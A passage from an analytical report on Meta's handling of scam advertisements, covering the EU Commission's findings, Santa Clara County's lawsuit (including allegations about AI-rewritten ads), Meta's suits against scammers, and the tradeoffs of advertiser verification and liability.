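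The Commission also found that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically. On this finding, Meta bears some responsibility for mass-produced scams if it controls accounts poorly, even if it reviews content well. The suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scams in bulk, training human reviewers better and exchanging warning signals with banks.

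Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company cited its use of verification and its removal totals, including 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year, but these totals do not show how much it missed.

Meta can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion at 2025 revenue. The amount would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

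BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, wants the Commission to extend the investigation to TikTok and Google, where it also found financial scams to be widespread. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* reports that Meta rejected nearly 43% of the advertisements flagged as illegal in BEUC's research.

### The Santa Clara suit and AI-written advertisements

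Santa Clara County sued Meta on 11 May 2026 on behalf of the people of California. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), a press release from a law firm working for the county, calls it the first such case by a local civil prosecutor in the United States. The county wants the court to order Meta to stop the alleged practices, repay victims and pay civil penalties.

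Many of the allegations come from the documents Reuters obtained, which Meta says give a selective view. The county also accuses Meta of helping to make the scams. It alleges that Meta's AI tools generate and test thousands of variations of an advertisement, which can make it more misleading, and that Meta's algorithms then steer scams toward people who have clicked on scams before.

The allegation about AI tools could be legally important. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them, but Meta's own software turned Horwitz's question about weekly returns into a promise. If he had accepted the new version and somebody had lost money, Meta would have found it harder to argue that the promise was entirely his. Courts have not settled how far the protection extends to text that a platform's own AI writes.

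Meta has since changed its terms. From 30 October 2026, advertisers are solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their advertisements, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. These terms can settle whether Meta or its customer bears a loss, but neither the county nor the victims agreed to them. They also give Meta little practical protection against an advertiser it cannot identify.

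### Meta's lawsuits against advertisers

In February 2026, Meta itself sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, including the Vietnamese advertiser discussed earlier, which is accused of cloaking. One group of Brazilian defendants allegedly used altered celebrity images and voices to sell fraudulent health products. Another group allegedly used deepfakes of a well-known doctor and sold courses teaching the same tactics. Meta accuses the Chinese company of using celebrities' images to lure people in the United States, Japan and elsewhere into supposed investment groups.

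Meta had already disabled the defendants' accounts, suspended their means of payment, blocked their domains and shared the information with other companies. A lawsuit could also bring damages or a court order, and may deter people who thought they risked only losing an account. But Meta has filed only a handful of suits, compared with the 159 million scam advertisements it removed in 2025. Each suit requires a defendant Meta can name, and collecting damages in another country is often difficult. The letters to former partners and the suit over the courses may have a wider effect, because one seller of evasion services can supply many scammers.

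### Small businesses, privacy and mistaken removals

A $20 verification check is trivial for a company that spends $5,000 a year on advertising. For someone who spends $50 to promote a village concert, it would raise the bill by 40% if the platform passed on the cost, and the paperwork might be a bigger obstacle than the price. Exempting low-risk advertisers would avoid this problem but could let scammers skip the check too. Stricter checks would also help small businesses if Santa Clara County is right that scammers drive up prices in Meta's ad auctions.

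Verification also requires platforms to collect sensitive documents. Taiwan requires platforms to keep identifying information and give it to the police within three days of a request. A platform could delete the documents after checking them, but it has to keep some record of the people it bans to stop them from returning. Public disclosure can also expose people who work from home or advertise on controversial subjects. Taiwan makes a small concession by letting verified, low-risk advertisers disclose either the publisher or the funder instead of both.

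Liability can encourage platforms to remove too much. Suppose a suspicious advertisement has a 10% chance of being a scam, and a scam would cost the platform $500 in compensation. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $50. If removing it loses only $5 in revenue, the platform will take it down, although nine out of ten such advertisements are honest. Taiwan's law adds to this incentive by protecting platforms from claims for damage they cause while complying. The risk to honest advertisements is smaller when the police have investigated before sending a notice than when a platform acts on its own suspicion.

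Universal verification would also make a wrongful ban harder to escape. At present, an honest shopkeeper whom Meta bans by mistake can open another account, just as a scammer can. If the ban were tied to legal identity, the shopkeeper could return only by winning an appeal.
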